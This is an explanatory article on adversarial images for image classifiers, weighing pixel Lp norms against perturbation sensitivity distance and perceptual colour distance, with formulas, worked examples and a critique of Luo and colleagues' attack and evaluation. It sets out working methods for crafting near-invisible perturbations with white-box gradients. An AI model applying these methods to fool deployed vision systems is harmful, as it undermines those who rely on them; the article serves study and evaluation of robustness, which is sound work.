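# Perturbation sensitivity distance and perceptual colour distance: two early ways of fitting adversarial images to human vision

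## Adversarial images, pixel norms and what the eye notices

An adversarial image is a picture altered so that a classifier, a program that sorts pictures into classes, gives a wrong answer while a person should see no change. The usual example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then raised some pixel values and lowered others by roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

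The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered image and the original. An attack, meaning a procedure for making such images, has to keep the perturbation below what a person would notice. Because it may revise the picture thousands of times, nobody can ask a person at every step, so a formula has to estimate what a person would notice. Most early attacks used the plain size of the perturbation in RGB space, which describes a colour by the red, green and blue values that an image file stores and a classifier reads. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers for *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* and found that 27 measured size this way, half of them because other papers had.

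Two papers proposed alternatives to pixel norms. In *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018) give more weight to a change in a smooth area than to the same change in a busy one. In *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) measure the change at each pixel with a standard formula for perceived colour difference.

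### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network assigns the image any wrong class, while a targeted attack, which is harder, must produce a wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. For example, *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a curly-coated retriever that a network classifies as a microwave. Luo and colleagues consider only targeted attacks, while Zhao and colleagues define both kinds.

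All the attacks described below assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's architecture and learned weights and can therefore compute its gradients. The classifier's loss, written $J$, measures error and grows as the probability of the correct class falls. The gradient of $J$ has one entry for each stored value in the image, giving the rate at which $J$ would change if that value rose slightly. From these entries, the attacker knows which values to raise and which to lower.

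An attacker can either look for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong answer, or fix a budget $\varepsilon$ and make the classifier as wrong as possible within it. Rony and colleagues point out that the fixed budget is the easier problem. An attacker who exceeds the budget can shrink the perturbation until it fits, but there is no equally simple way to turn a correctly classified image into a misclassified one.

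### Three norms and a worked example

An Lp norm condenses a perturbation into a single number. For changes $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$ to the $n$ stored values of an image,

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 2$ this is Euclidean length. As $p$ grows without limit, the formula approaches the largest single change, which is the L∞ norm. L0, which the formula doesn't cover, counts the pixels that differ by any amount. Some authors instead count the values that differ, and a colour pixel has three values. L1, the sum of the absolute changes, was less common in the early attacks, but researchers still study it, as the title of *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) indicates.

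A photograph shows trees under a clear sky, with pixel values from 0 to 255. One perturbation lowers the red, green and blue values of 75 scattered sky pixels by 40 each, and another does the same to 75 pixels in the foliage. Each perturbation changes 225 values by 40, so both have an L2 norm of $\sqrt{225 \times 40^2} = 600$. Both also have an L∞ norm of 40 and an L0 norm, counted in pixels, of 75. The altered pixels form dark specks in the sky, where neighbouring pixels are almost identical, but they are hard to find in the foliage, where neighbours may already differ by 40 or more. No Lp norm can distinguish the two cases, because it depends only on the changes, not on the image they are made to.

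The L2 norm also doesn't determine how the attacker distributes the change. If the attacker spreads a change with an L2 norm of 600 evenly over all 268,203 values of a 299 × 299 photograph, each value changes by little more than one level.

As early as 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* noted that the usual norms need not match how large a perturbation looks, but called this "a fairly technical point of little importance in practice", except for choosing the direction of an attack.

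### The baseline attacks

Luo and colleagues compare their attack with iterated FGSM, JSMA and L-BFGS. Zhao and colleagues compare theirs with iterated FGSM, C&W and DDN. These baselines differ mainly in which norm they use and whether they minimise or bound it.

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J).$$

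Each value moves by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, so the method bounds the L∞ norm of the perturbation at $\varepsilon$. The iterated form, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes many smaller steps and clips any value that moves more than $\varepsilon$ from the original. The bound applies to each value separately, with no separate limit on the total change, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the visible noise in the iterated method's images to this.

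The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) uses the L0 norm. It maps how strongly each pixel affects the classification, changes the most influential one, and repeats until the classifier outputs the target class. It aims to change few pixels, but the L0 norm doesn't measure how much each one changes.

The first of these attacks, L-BFGS, is named after the optimisation routine it uses. It minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's L2 norm and a term that falls as the classifier goes wrong, while keeping every pixel value within the legal range. The attacker has to search for the weight that balances the two terms.

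The attack known as C&W refines that idea. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give one attack for each of the three norms. The L2 version minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + \lambda f(x'), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right),$$

where $t$ is the target class and $Z$ holds the classifier's raw scores, before it converts them into probabilities. The term $f$ falls as the target class pulls ahead of its nearest rival, and it stops falling once the lead reaches $\kappa$, the confidence margin. With $\kappa = 0$ a bare win is enough. A higher $\kappa$ demands a more confident mistake, which generally takes a larger perturbation. The best weight $\lambda$ varies enormously from image to image: on handwritten digits Rony and colleagues found values from $2^{-11}$ to $2^{5}$. The attacker therefore runs the whole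 optimisation several times for each picture.

Rony and colleagues' decoupled direction and norm (DDN) attack also seeks a minimal L2 norm, but it avoids that search because it has no weight to tune. At each step, it uses the gradient to find a new direction, then rescales the perturbation to a set length. It shortens that length by a small factor if the current image already fools the classifier and lengthens it if not. In untargeted attacks on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, DDN took less than 10 minutes and C&W took more than 35 hours.

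Attackers kept to norms partly for convenience. A gradient-based attack needs a distance measure with a usable gradient, and the L2 norm has a simple one. Shrinking a perturbation to a given L2 length also takes only one multiplication. In 2018, Rony and colleagues acknowledged that L2 distance captures perceived similarity imperfectly, but they described finding a differentiable measure that does capture it as still an open research problem.

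### What people see in images with small norms

A norm can stand in for a human observer only if images that look alike are close under that norm and images that are close under it look alike. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that Lp-norms meet neither condition.

They base the first half on other researchers' work with rotated and shifted pictures. A 32 × 32 thumbnail of a dog or a horse still looks much like the original after it is rotated and shifted slightly. Yet at least 3,010 of its 3,072 values have changed, and the largest change is at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The L2 distance between the two images is at least 15.83, out of a possible 55.43.

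They tested the second half in three online studies with 399 participants, one study per norm. Each participant saw 25 images and chose the best of ten labels for each. One group saw unaltered images, and another saw ordinary adversarial images, made to fool only a network. A third group saw images that stayed within a similar distance of the originals but were designed to mislead people as well.

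For L0, the researchers used handwritten digits. JSMA changed 4.90% of the pixels on average to fool the network. A member of the team then edited the same digits by hand in a photo editor, changing 4.48%, or about 35 of 784 pixels. For L2 and L∞, the researchers used colour thumbnails of animals and vehicles and guided the attack with structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares brightness, contrast and local structure in two images. They raised the score for the ordinary adversarial images and lowered it for the misleading ones.

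| Norm | Limit on the change | Correct labels, unaltered images | Correct labels, ordinary adversarial images | Correct labels, images made to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | about 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ | 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Changing thirty-five pixels is enough to turn one digit into another, and people who saw the hand-edited digits were nearly as confident in their wrong answers as the other participants were in their right ones. In the L∞ study, even the ordinary adversarial images made people somewhat less accurate.

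The limits in the two colour studies were generous, though. An L2 distance of 6, spread evenly over a thumbnail, shifts every value by about 28 levels out of 255, and an L∞ limit of 0.1 allows shifts of about 25, compared with roughly one level for the panda. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that tighter limits might keep people from being misled, but the attacks might then fail. They also do not claim that the adversarial images in earlier papers were visibly altered. Their misleading images show changes that the norm limit allows, which can be much worse than the changes a particular attack makes.

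Labelling is also a coarse test of visibility. Someone can read a speckled 7 as a 7 and still see the specks, so the 97% for JSMA is weak evidence about whether anyone noticed the alteration. A finer test uses the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that an observer detects at a stated rate under stated viewing conditions. Sen and colleagues had 42 people strengthen a perturbation one step at a time until they could just tell the picture from the original. On a photograph of a cat, the median participant noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at 62 levels. When the 288 red values were around the cat's eyes, the median participant noticed the change at 37 levels. If the values in both perturbations change by the same number of levels, every Lp norm gives the perturbations the same size, so no choice of $p$ can explain the difference.

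### Busy surroundings and unequal colour steps

Luo and colleagues start with how the surroundings affect whether a change is visible. In a photograph of a room, they change ten pixels by a fixed amount, once on a disordered desk and once on a plain black bag on the floor. The change is hard to find on the desk but easy to see on the bag. They explain this by contrast masking, in which a change must be larger to be detected when the pattern around it has strong contrast. Vision scientists had measured this effect in laboratory experiments decades earlier.

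Zhao and colleagues start from the fact that equal steps in RGB do not look equal. They fill a small square with a saturated green (red 15, green 240, blue 15) and add random noise of up to 15 levels either way to one channel. The noise shows as a mottled texture in the green channel, but they cannot see the same noise on screen in the blue channel. They offer the picture as a demonstration and report no test of it with observers. The two perturbations are equal in every Lp norm. Colour scientists built the CIELAB space and the CIEDE2000 formula to correct for this kind of unevenness.

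Visibility also depends on scale. Spatial frequency measures how finely a pattern varies across the visual field, in cycles per degree of visual angle. When a viewer steps back from the screen, the spatial frequency of everything on it rises, and fine noise that was easily visible at reading distance can disappear, even though the pixel values, and therefore the norms, stay the same.

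## How perturbation sensitivity distance is calculated

Luo and colleagues conclude from the desk and the black bag that an attacker should change pixels whose neighbours already differ from one another. To build this into an attack, they measure how much the values around each pixel vary, weight any change to that pixel by one divided by this figure, and add up the weighted changes. They call the total a "human perceptual distance". Later papers, including *GreedyFool* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), call it perturbation sensitivity distance.

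### From local variation to a distance

The calculation starts with a square window of $n \times n$ pixels around the pixel $x_i$, and with the standard deviation of the values inside it:

$$SD(x_i) = \left(\frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{j \in W_i} (x_j - m_i)^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

Here $W_i$ is the set of pixels in the window and $m_i$ is their average value. Luo and colleagues give the example of $n = 3$, where the window holds the pixel and its eight neighbours. The perturbation sensitivity is the reciprocal,

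$$Sen(x_i) = \frac{1}{SD(x_i)},$$

which they describe as the attention that one unit of change at this pixel would draw. To get the distance between the original image $X$ and the altered image $X^*$, they multiply the change $\delta_i$ at each pixel by the sensitivity there and sum over all $N$ pixels:

$$D(X^*, X) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_i \cdot Sen(x_i).$$

They scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so one level in an ordinary image file is 1/255, or about 0.004.

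Suppose eight pixels at 0.50 surround a centre pixel at 0.53. The average is 0.5033. The centre lies 0.0267 above it and each neighbour 0.0033 below it, and the nine squared differences add up to 0.0008. Dividing by nine and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.0094, and the sensitivity is the reciprocal of that, about 106. If the nine pixels instead form a checkerboard of 0.2 and 0.8, with 0.8 at the centre and the corners, the squared differences add up to 0.8, a thousand times as much, and the sensitivity falls to about 3.4.

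| | Smooth patch | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| Values in the window | eight at 0.50, centre at 0.53 | five at 0.8, four at 0.2 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0094 | 0.298 |
| Sensitivity | 106 | 3.4 |
| Cost of changing the centre by 0.01 | 1.06 | 0.034 |
| Change to the centre that costs 1 | 0.0094 (2.4 levels of 255) | 0.298 (76 levels of 255) |

An attacker could therefore change about thirty checkerboard pixels by 0.01 for the price of changing one smooth pixel by the same amount.

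Each term in the sum is the number of local standard deviations by which a pixel's value changes. The change and the standard deviation are in the same units, so the units cancel and the term is the same whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255.

The two perturbations to the photograph of trees under a clear sky are the same size under every Lp norm, because each changed 225 values by 40 levels, but their perturbation sensitivity distances can differ. If the standard deviation is 2 levels in the sky and 40 in the foliage, and each colour value counts separately, the sky perturbation has a distance of 4,500 and the foliage perturbation a distance of 225.

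### What the formula assumes

If $\delta_i$ is the size of the change, $D$ is an L1 norm in which each pixel has its own weight. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) adapts the measure to tables of numbers and describes it as a normalised L1 distance. A table has no neighbouring pixels, so each column's weight comes from its standard deviation across the whole dataset.

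Like any L1 norm, $D$ does not distinguish between spread-out and concentrated changes. Where the sensitivities are equal, changing ten pixels by 0.01 each gives the same distance as changing one pixel by 0.10. Under the L2 norm, the single large change gives a distance about three times as high. A viewer might well notice one pixel that is off by 25 levels and miss ten that are off by two or three, but the formula gives the attacker no reason to prefer the ten. $D$ also does not depend on whether the ten altered pixels are close together or far apart.

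The distance also grows with the size of the image, because the sum isn't divided by the number of pixels, so a limit that suits one image size can't be relied on for another. Suppose an attack moves every value by 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.1 everywhere. A 32 × 32 colour thumbnail has 3,072 values, which gives a distance of about 307. A 299 × 299 photograph would have a distance of about 26,800, although the change at each point is no easier to see. Wei and Liu (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception*, report a version of the measure for FGSM. It averaged 47.63 on the thumbnails of CIFAR-10 and 1,152 on the larger photographs of ImageNet, even though FGSM's step was half as large on ImageNet.

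The strongest assumption is that sensitivity is the reciprocal of the standard deviation. Doubling the standard deviation therefore doubles the change an attacker can make at the same distance, however smooth or busy the patch already is. In the checkerboard, moving the centre pixel by 76 levels, almost a third of the full range, adds the same distance as moving it by 2.4 levels in the smooth patch. Luo and colleagues cite research on contrast masking to support the claim that tolerance rises with local variation, but they give no measurements showing that it rises in exact proportion.

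This makes the weights change sharply with small pixel differences in smooth regions. In an image with 256 levels, a 3 × 3 window has its lowest nonzero standard deviation when one pixel differs from the other eight by one level, which gives a sensitivity of about 811. If that pixel differs by two levels, the sensitivity drops to about 406, though the two patches would look almost identical. A window split as evenly as possible between black and white has a sensitivity of about 2.

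No value of $D$ corresponds to a detection threshold. A distance of 1 means that one pixel has moved by one local standard deviation, or that many pixels have moved by fractions that add up to one. On a scale built from just noticeable differences, it would mean that observers detect the change at some stated rate, but Luo and colleagues report no experiment that ties $D$ to what people detect. Users have to choose the largest allowed distance by looking at the images, and Luo and colleagues chose 70 for one of their own experiments. The name "human perceptual distance" therefore overstates what $D$ measures, since they derived it from pixel statistics.

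### What the definition leaves open

Sensitivity is undefined where the standard deviation is zero, because the formula divides by it. This is common in MNIST, one of the two datasets that Luo and colleagues attack. Its images show handwritten digits on a plain background, where most windows contain nine identical pixels. Luo and colleagues cite this "large uniform background" as a reason why sensitivities are higher in MNIST, but do not say what value they used there.

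They must have used some rule, since they report finite distances on MNIST for FGSM, which they say tends to make small changes across the whole image. One obvious remedy is to set a floor under the standard deviation, but the distance then depends heavily on the floor chosen. A floor of 0.01 caps the sensitivity at 100 and a floor of 0.001 caps it at 1,000, so a speck on a blank background adds ten times as much to the distance with the lower floor.

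Wei and Liu set the sensitivity to 1 wherever the standard deviation is 1 or less. This rule works only if pixel values run from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation can never exceed 0.5, so every pixel gets the same weight and the measure becomes the L1 norm. Their published figures suggest that they used the 0 to 1 scale. FGSM moves nearly every value by its full step, which was 0.0156 on CIFAR-10, and 3,072 values times 0.0156 is 47.9, close to the reported 47.63. For ImageNet, the same calculation gives 1,174 if the images measured 224 × 224 pixels, a common size, and the reported figure is 1,152.

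Luo and colleagues also print $\delta_i$ without absolute value bars. Taken literally, their formula gives a distance of −3.18 when the centre of the smooth patch is lowered from 0.53 to 0.50, and zero when one pixel is raised and another of equal sensitivity is lowered by the same amount. Their own attack adds a fixed positive amount to the pixels it selects, so the problem may never arise there. But they also calculate distances for images made by FGSM, which raises some values and lowers others. They almost certainly meant the absolute change, which is how Wei and Liu write it.

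Other restatements have kept the slip or added to it. Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, reprint the sum without absolute values. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses the pixel's own value instead of the change in that value, so the formula as written would give a large distance even for an unaltered picture.

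Luo and colleagues do not explain how to combine the red, green and blue values in colour images. Their formula sums over "pixels", but a CIFAR-10 thumbnail has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 stored values. One could calculate a standard deviation within each channel and add up the three results, or first convert the picture to shades of grey. If the three channels vary alike and change by the same amount, the first method gives three times the distance of the second, which makes a limit such as 70 three times as strict. In their own measure, Liu and colleagues calculate the standard deviation within each channel and weight red by 0.299, green by 0.587 and blue by 0.114. A change in blue therefore adds about a fifth as much to the distance as the same change in green, if both channels vary equally. Luo and colleagues have no such weights, so with either method their formula cannot reflect the difference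 that Zhao and colleagues demonstrated with noise on a green square.

It is also unclear whether the sensitivities stay fixed while the attack runs. The attack alters the picture in rounds, and at the end of each round the printed procedure replaces the original image with the altered one. If the next round takes its standard deviations from the new image, each altered pixel raises the standard deviation around it, so further changes there add less to the distance. In the smooth patch, raising the centre from 0.53 to 1.00 puts a white dot on mid-grey. The distance for this dot is about 50 using the sensitivity of the original patch, but only about 3 using that of the altered patch. In the second case, no larger change to that one pixel could bring the distance above 3.2, whatever the range of values.

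The window size and the treatment of the image's edges matter less, but they also change the result. Suppose a sky pixel at 0.8 lies two columns from a dark tree trunk at 0.2. A 3 × 3 window contains only sky, so the standard deviation is zero and the sensitivity is undefined. A 5 × 5 window includes one column of the trunk, and the sensitivity is about 4. For pixels on the image's border, part of the window falls outside the image. With a 3 × 3 window, this affects 124 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 thumbnail. Wei and Liu use only the neighbours that exist.

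Anyone who programs the measure has to settle these questions. Zhao Lijun (2019), who is not the Zhao of the colour-distance paper, published code that takes the absolute change, handles each colour channel separately, reads the standard deviations from the unaltered image and mirrors the picture at its borders. These choices are sensible, but the code then multiplies the change by the standard deviation instead of dividing by it, which reverses the measure's weighting. A change of 0.01 adds about 0.0001 to the distance in the smooth patch and 0.003 in the checkerboard, and a speck on a blank background adds nothing.

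## The attack built on perturbation sensitivity distance

Luo and colleagues use the distance to limit how much an attacker can change an image. The attacker picks a target class and a maximum distance, $D_{max}$, then looks for the altered image within that limit that the classifier assigns to the target class most decisively. The misclassification should also survive compression or noise that may affect the image before it reaches the classifier. If the attacker changes the image only just enough to cause an error, a little noise can restore the correct classification.

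### Widening the gap

To measure how decisive the wrong answer is, they take the probability of the target class and subtract the highest probability of any other class:

$$Gap(X^*) = P_t - \max_{i \neq t} P_i.$$

The attack then tries to solve

$$\max_{X^*} \; Gap(X^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(X^*, X) \le D_{max}.$$

They illustrate the idea with two adversarial images made from the same picture. The network gives "ship" a probability of 0.60 for both. Its second choice, "dog", gets 0.12 for one image and 0.34 for the other, so the gaps are 0.48 and 0.26. After JPEG compression at quality 60, the network still labels the image with the wider gap a ship, by 0.50 to 0.28, but it labels the other a dog, by 0.52 to 0.36. This example shows that the gap can affect whether the label survives compression, but a single pair of images doesn't show how often that happens.

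The gap is most informative when the target's probability is moderate. With ten classes and "ship" at 0.60, the nearest rival's probability could be from 0.04 to 0.40, so the gap could be from 0.20 to 0.56. With "ship" at 0.95, the gap must lie between 0.90 and 0.94, so maximising it is almost the same as maximising the target's probability.

Luo and colleagues write that earlier attacks only maximised the target class's probability. This is wrong about the C&W attack, which they do not cite. C&W already widens the gap between the target class's score and the highest score among the other classes.

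The maximum in the gap formula is not differentiable where two rivals tie, so Luo and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation. For two probabilities it is

$$\max(x, y) \approx \frac{\log(e^{kx} + e^{ky})}{k}.$$

For 0.2 and 0.1, the true maximum is 0.2. The approximation gives 0.84 with $k = 1$ and 0.2000005 with $k = 100$. The exponentials exaggerate the difference between the two numbers, and a larger $k$ exaggerates it more. At $k = 100$ the first exponential is about 22,000 times the second, so the smaller probability hardly affects the result. With more than two classes, the sum runs over all the target's rivals:

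$$Gap(X^*) \approx P_t - \frac{1}{k} \log \sum_{i \neq t} e^{kP_i}.$$

The attack uses the gradient of this expression, so $k$ also determines how the downward push is divided among the rival classes. In the example with two rivals, $k = 1$ puts 52% of the push on the class at 0.2 and 48% on the class at 0.1, while $k = 100$ puts nearly all of it on the class at 0.2. Luo and colleagues do not report the $k$ they used. The smoothing is less necessary than they suggest, because a maximum has an ordinary gradient everywhere except at ties, and C&W runs gradient descent on a formula that contains a maximum.

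### Choosing which pixels to change

Even if every altered pixel moves by the same amount, the attacker has to decide which pixels to alter. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 pixels out of 100, and Luo and colleagues point out that trying them all in every round would take far too long. They score each pixel separately instead, with a quantity they call perturbation priority:

$$PerturbPriority(x_i) = \frac{\nabla_{x_i} Gap(X^*)}{Sen(x_i)}.$$

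The gradient is the gap gained per unit of change to the pixel, and the sensitivity is the distance added per unit of change, so their ratio is the gap gained per unit of distance. Luo and colleagues describe this ratio less exactly, as the gain from one "unit" of perturbation. In the earlier example, a pixel in the smooth patch has a sensitivity of 106 and a checkerboard pixel has a sensitivity of 3.4, so the smooth-patch pixel needs a gradient about 31 times as steep to get the same priority.

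Each round has four steps:

1. Calculate the perturbation priority of every pixel in the current image.
2. Sort the pixels by priority and take the 20 with the highest.
3. Raise each of them by 0.01, about two and a half levels out of 255.
4. Recalculate the distance from the original, and start another round if it is still below $D_{max}$.

The procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the step that looks best at the moment and never reverses one. It also scores each pixel separately, using a gradient that gives the effect of changing that pixel slightly while the others stay fixed. The combined effect of changing 20 pixels can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Small steps reduce this error, and the attack recalculates the gradients in each round.

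The number of rounds the attack can run before it reaches the distance limit depends almost entirely on where the pixels are. Luo and colleagues used a limit of 70 on CIFAR-10. In a smooth area with a sensitivity of 106, raising 20 pixels by 0.01 adds 21.2 to the distance, so three rounds fit under the limit. In a busy area with a sensitivity of 3.4, the same round adds only 0.68, so about 100 rounds fit. The changes to all pixels add up to 0.6 in the smooth area and about 20 in the busy one.

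The printed procedure checks the limit only before each round, so in the smooth area it would start a fourth round and finish at about 85. These counts also depend on the sensitivities keeping their starting values. They are more likely to do so in the version that Luo and colleagues published in the AAAI conference proceedings, because it omits the step that replaces the original image after each round.

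### The perturbations this allows

The attack therefore takes many small steps, concentrated on pixels whose surroundings vary, in texture, in clutter and at the edges of objects. In a handwritten digit, these pixels are mostly at the borders of the pen strokes, because the background is uniform.

The attack does not limit how far a single pixel can move in total. The 0.01 applies to each round, so a pixel that ranks among the top 20 in fifty rounds rises by 0.50, half the full range. In surroundings as busy as the checkerboard, twenty pixels could each go from black to white, and the distance would be just under 70. Whether pixels move this far depends on how the gradients shift as the picture changes. Luo and colleagues do not report how many pixels their attack altered or how far the most altered pixel moved.

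As printed, the attack can only brighten pixels, because it picks those with the highest priorities and always adds to their values. It skips pixels that would widen the gap just as much if they were darkened. No step stops a white pixel from exceeding the maximum allowed value. A working program would need to clip such values, and it could easily darken pixels as well.

The attack has no rule about colour either. If a programmer treats the red, green and blue values as separate pixels, thirty steps on the red value alone turn a mid-grey pixel (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) pink (0.8, 0.5, 0.5). The distance depends on how much the red values around the pixel vary, not on whether anything nearby is pink.

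Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, kept the idea of hiding changes where the image varies and added both missing rules. They allow a colour value $x_{ij}$, for pixel $i$ and channel $j$, to change only to

$$y_{ij} = (1 + \lambda_i \sigma_{ij})\, x_{ij},$$

where $\sigma_{ij}$ depends on the local variation and $\lambda_i$ has a fixed maximum size. This caps the total change at each pixel, however useful a larger one would be to the attacker. The three channels share the same $\lambda_i$, so they brighten or darken together. If $\lambda_i \sigma_{ij}$ is 0.25 in every channel, a brown pixel at (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) becomes (0.75, 0.5, 0.25), which is lighter but has the same proportions of red, green and blue.

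To get $\sigma_{ij}$, Croce and Hein calculate the standard deviation over three pixels along the pixel's row and over three along its column, then take the square root of the smaller value. In a uniform area $\sigma_{ij}$ is zero and the pixel cannot change at all, so the problem of dividing by zero never arises. Taking the smaller value also blocks changes along horizontal and vertical edges. Their attack succeeds on 50–70% of images against standard networks, which they note is lower than the commonly used attacks achieve. The caps may not account for the whole shortfall, because the attack also tries to change as few pixels as possible.

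### How visible the altered images were

Luo and colleagues trained one network on MNIST's 28 × 28 greyscale digits and another on CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 colour images. Each network has four convolutional layers, which respond to small local patterns, with a pooling layer after each pair to shrink the output. Two fully connected layers then compute the class scores. The CIFAR-10 network has twice as many filters in each convolutional layer as the MNIST network. The MNIST network classifies 99.18% of images correctly and the CIFAR-10 network 84.21%. Both networks are small, and the experiments include no full-size photographs.

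For the visibility test, Luo and colleagues gave each of the 10,000 test images in each dataset a random target class and attacked the image until the network output that class. They did the same with L-BFGS, iterated FGSM and JSMA, and refer readers to the original papers for those attacks' settings.

They print the results for eight images, four from each dataset, including an airplane that the network classifies as a dog and a deer that it classifies as a truck. They judge that their own versions look nearly the same as the originals and that JSMA's look the worst, because JSMA pushes pixels to their maximum value regardless of where they are in the image. L-BFGS and FGSM fall in between. They tested no observers, so the only evidence from human vision is their own judgement of these eight images and the reader's.

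They also calculated the average perturbation sensitivity distance for each attack. The proceedings version gives two sets of figures, one per dataset:

| Attack | Lower set | Higher set |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues' attack | 44.78 | 51.98 |
| L-BFGS | 58.23 | 69.12 |
| Iterated FGSM | 65.23 | 78.23 |
| JSMA | 80.34 | 92.25 |

It is unclear which pair of distances belongs to which dataset. The text lists 44.78 and 80.34 for MNIST and 51.98 and 92.25 for CIFAR-10, but the next paragraph gives two explanations for why distances are larger on MNIST. The order of the labels in the chart suggests that the distances are indeed larger on MNIST and that the datasets were swapped where the numbers are listed.

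On either reading, the distance for Luo and colleagues' attack is about a quarter below that of L-BFGS and 44% below that of JSMA. They take this as evidence that the distance reflects visual similarity, but the argument is close to circular. Their attack divides by sensitivity when it chooses pixels in order to keep this distance small, while the other three attacks do not use sensitivity at all, so theirs would be expected to come out lowest.

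The order of the three baselines is slightly better evidence, because none of them uses the distance, and JSMA comes last both in the table and in the authors' judgement of the pictures. But JSMA would also come last under the L∞ norm, because it makes the largest changes to single pixels. To show that the new distance improves on the old norms, the test would need to include images that the distance and the norms rank differently.

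Luo and colleagues say they found empirically that distances below the limit of 70 "would not raise much human attention", but they don't explain how they found this. By that standard, the average L-BFGS image is acceptable on both datasets, at 58.23 and 69.12. Either the limit is too high, or their attack's advantage over L-BFGS lies mostly in a range where few people would notice the changes.

The FGSM figures are also hard to reconcile with the formula. If the standard deviation were 0.1 everywhere in a CIFAR-10 thumbnail, changing all 3,072 values by one level out of 255 would give a distance of about 120. Many patches are smoother than that, which would make the distance larger, yet the reported average is 65 or 78. The changes may have been smaller than an image file can store, or the sum may include each pixel once instead of once per colour channel.

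C&W, which was already available, is missing from the comparison. It would have been a more demanding test than L-BFGS.

### Survival under noise and compression

In the second experiment, Luo and colleagues gave every attack the same limit of 70 on CIFAR-10. They then added Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel value by a random amount, to the altered images at five strengths. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 levels out of 255. The table gives the percentage of adversarial images that the network still assigned to the target class.

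| Standard deviation of the noise | Luo and colleagues' attack | JSMA | L-BFGS | Iterated FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98.5% | 98.25% | 86.8% | 82.5% |
| 0.10 | 94.0% | 88.5% | 82.0% | 79.5% |
| 0.15 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 62.6% | 64% |
| 0.20 | 68.5% | 55.12% | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 33.2% | 28.6% | 21.5% |

With light noise, JSMA does as well as the new attack. With the strongest noise, the new attack's images still fool the network almost twice as often as JSMA's and nearly three times as often as FGSM's. After JPEG compression, 76% of the new attack's images still fool the network, compared with 52.3% of FGSM's. The new attack also has the highest success rate after blurring and after changes in contrast and brightness. Luo and colleagues tested only image files, which they never printed or photographed, but they call these results success "in the physical world".

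They credit the result to the wider gap. But they attribute JSMA's second place to its large changes to few pixels, which are harder for noise to mask. Their own attack also concentrates its changes on selected pixels, so the same explanation may account for part of its success. They could have separated the two causes by running their attack once with the target's probability in place of the gap, and once without dividing by sensitivity, but they report neither test.

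The shared limit also favours their attack, because only their attack deliberately looks for places where a change adds little to the distance. At the same distance, it can therefore change pixel values much more than FGSM can, and a larger change should survive more noise. The comparison is fair only if two images with the same perturbation sensitivity distance are equally hard to tell from their originals, and the visibility test did not establish that.

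The percentages may also describe different sets of images. Luo and colleagues count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and assigned to the target class after it. JSMA needed an average distance of more than 80 to reach the target class, so under a limit of 70 it must have failed on some images, and those are left out of its percentage. The paper does not give the number of images or the share on which each attack initially succeeded. Guo and colleagues, who later used the distance to compare the robustness of networks, also average it over successful attacks only, so an attack that works only on easy images can get a misleadingly low distance.

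The absence of C&W also matters here because its confidence margin lets an attacker require the decisive mistakes that Luo and colleagues expect to survive noise. L-BFGS looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake, and Luo and colleagues do not explain how they made it use the rest of the budget.

The way a baseline is programmed can also change the result considerably. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) examined attacks that other researchers had rewritten for a comparison. Their version of JSMA succeeded 76% of the time, while the official code reached 95%. Over 16 runs, the success rate of their version of FGSM had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. Luo and colleagues give no error bars and few details of their baselines, so differences of a few points between attacks are weak evidence that one is better. Their attack's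 29-point lead over JSMA under the strongest noise is too large to dismiss for this reason, but it comes from one small network and a limit that they set by eye.

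## Where local variation fails to predict visibility

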